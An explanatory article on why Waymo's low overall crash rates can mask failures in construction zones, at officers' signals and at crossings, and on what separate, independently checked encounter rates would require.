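Turning crashes can make up a smaller share of self-driving cars' crashes even if the cars don't turn more safely, because the share also falls when other drivers run into them more often. Crash rates per mile rule out this explanation for Waymo's cars, which had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions than the benchmark and 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes. Front-to-rear crashes now account for almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

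Some crashes may result from the self-driving car's own caution. Understanding AI describes a review of 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. When the Waymo made a mistake, it was nearly always being too cautious, as when one stopped on a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge.

Jang also found problems that could mislead anyone using the federal data. For example, the self-driving car was the only vehicle towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. Companies tow their self-driving cars whenever the cars can't resume driving, so a tow is weak evidence of a serious crash. Empty cars also account for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often someone is hurt in driverless crashes and in human-driven ones.

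### How a good average can hide a weak spot

None of Jang's 11 crash types identifies a construction zone or a police officer. A high crash rate in such situations would be even harder to detect in an overall rate. Suppose one mile in 1,000 passes through a construction zone, and Waymo's cars have ten times as many injury crashes per mile there as average human drivers have overall. Waymo's overall rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, which is 81% below the human rate instead of 82%.

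Most failures in these situations don't appear in crash statistics, because nobody crashes. The three Waymos that entered the closure on Route 101 in November 2026 hit nothing. *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* (DeLatte, 2026) reports that a deputy constable had to drive an empty Waymo out of the way of emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion. If a robotaxi delayed an ambulance and the patient died as a result, crash statistics wouldn't include the death.

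Waymo can therefore have an excellent crash record despite what CBT News calls "a string of recent recalls", because the recalls mostly concern behaviour that the crash figures barely measure.

### Records of failures without a crash

Austin's public dashboard lists collisions, near misses, stalled cars and cars that ignored police directions. The Austin Chronicle wrote in spring 2026 that the dashboard had 248 reports dating back to 2023. People submit the reports and nobody verifies them independently. Two people may report the same stalled car, and a failure that nobody notices at 3 am may go unreported.

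The dashboard's 248 reports cover self-driving cars in general, and Cruise also drove in Austin before it shut down. Dividing the reports by the 21 million rider-only miles Waymo had driven there by June 2026, which gives about 12 per million miles, therefore does not give a reliable rate for Waymo. The total also mixes blocked ambulances with minor annoyances, so even a correct rate would be hard to interpret.

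Recall filings are more reliable and explain what went wrong. Waymo's May 2026 filing on construction zones gives dates and causes for 13 events but omits how many closures the cars handled correctly, so the failure rate could be one closure in ten or one in 10,000. The number of recalled cars is usually the size of the fleet, so it doesn't help in estimating that rate. NHTSA's file on the girl in Santa Monica similarly lists one crash and 3,067 vehicles, with no count of children the cars had passed safely.

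Citation counts have the same gap, and they also depend on enforcement. Austin's school district issued at least 25 citations to self-driving cars for passing stopped school buses. Someone has to witness each violation and have a way to cite a car with no driver, and city officials still want a clearer procedure for doing so. A month without citations may mean that the cars have improved or that schools were closed.

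Since 2014, California has required companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision that causes damage, even a scratched bumper. These reports don't cover a car that drives between two cones into a lane where people are working without hitting anything. The state's newer reports on immobilised cars cover some incidents without a collision, but they may not include a car that blocks a junction until remote staff advise it.

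Federal crash reports have covered fewer minor events since June 2025, when NHTSA raised the reporting threshold to bring it closer to what people report to the police. The change makes comparisons with human drivers easier, but the excluded reports of light contact might have given early warning of more serious problems. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the data aren't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

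### Total harm or separate rates

One view is that total harm is what matters and that it has fallen. Average human drivers would have had about 841 more injury crashes than Waymo over the same distance, 55 of them serious. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected self-driving cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths human drivers cause.

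Waymo adds that the average includes plenty of difficult driving. Its cars regularly meet pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles and drivers who run red lights. If the cars handled these situations badly, they would crash far more often.

Blocked ambulances and similar failures, which the crash figures leave out, would cancel out this benefit only if they had killed or seriously injured people in about 55 incidents. Public reports suggest the actual number is far lower. Teoh and colleagues warn that robotaxis could also reduce the benefit by adding traffic. But at Waymo's current injury rate, injury crashes would increase only if its cars drove more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced.

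This is a strong argument for allowing robotaxis on city streets, but it doesn't establish whether they should be allowed on freeways or whether cones will keep them out of a work zone. A pedestrian downtown may be much safer because of Waymo while a worker on Route 101 is in more danger, and combined statistics don't show the worker's risk.

Separate rates for construction zones, officers' signals and crossings could also help people spot a problem before anyone gets hurt. A car that drives into an empty closed lane has made the same mistake as one that hits a worker there. The Austin Chronicle reported that Austin council member Paige Ellis told a city meeting it was only a matter of time before the cars' failures turned deadly.

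Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon who wants policymakers to plan for more self-driving cars, also wants independent checks on companies' data and mandatory reporting of crash rates and mileage, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows*.

### What a separate rate would require

A useful rate needs a count of every encounter, including those the car handled well, and a fixed definition of failure. It also needs a source other than the car to check the count. For the three situations, these might be:

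| Situation | Encounter | Failure | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction zone | The car's route meets a lane or ramp that a crew has closed or moved | The car enters the closed area or blocks the open lane | Road authorities' records and roadside cameras |
| Officer's signal | An officer directs the car's lane | The car moves against the signal, or fails to move when told to | Police logs and body cameras |
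| Crossing | A pedestrian is waiting or crossing when the car still has room to stop | The car doesn't give way where the law requires it, or forces the person to stop or step back | Cameras at a sample of crossings |

The outside check matters because a car's automatic count includes only what its software recognises. If the software misses the signs for a closed ramp, the count will leave out both the encounter and the failure, so the software with the worst perception would appear to have the best rate.

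Companies should also separate encounters that the car handled alone from those where remote staff helped. Otherwise a company could improve its score by having its cars request help more often, which would leave the fleet more exposed to a staff shortage in an emergency.

Measuring such rates takes much less driving than measuring a death rate. By the same formula, if a fleet obeys officers in 3,000 encounters without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000. If one ride in 1,000 involved an officer, Waymo's 500,000 rides a week would provide that many encounters in six weeks, perhaps before the next major software release. The encounters should be at different sites, because five cars passing the same closure are closer to one test than to five.

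Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their mileage by month, location and whether anyone was supervising the car. Encounters would need the same breakdown, plus the software version, so that an old version's good record couldn't hide a fault in a new one.

The last requirement is a comparable rate for human drivers. Researchers could film a closed ramp for a week and count how many human drivers and robotaxis reached it, and how many of each drove past the cones.
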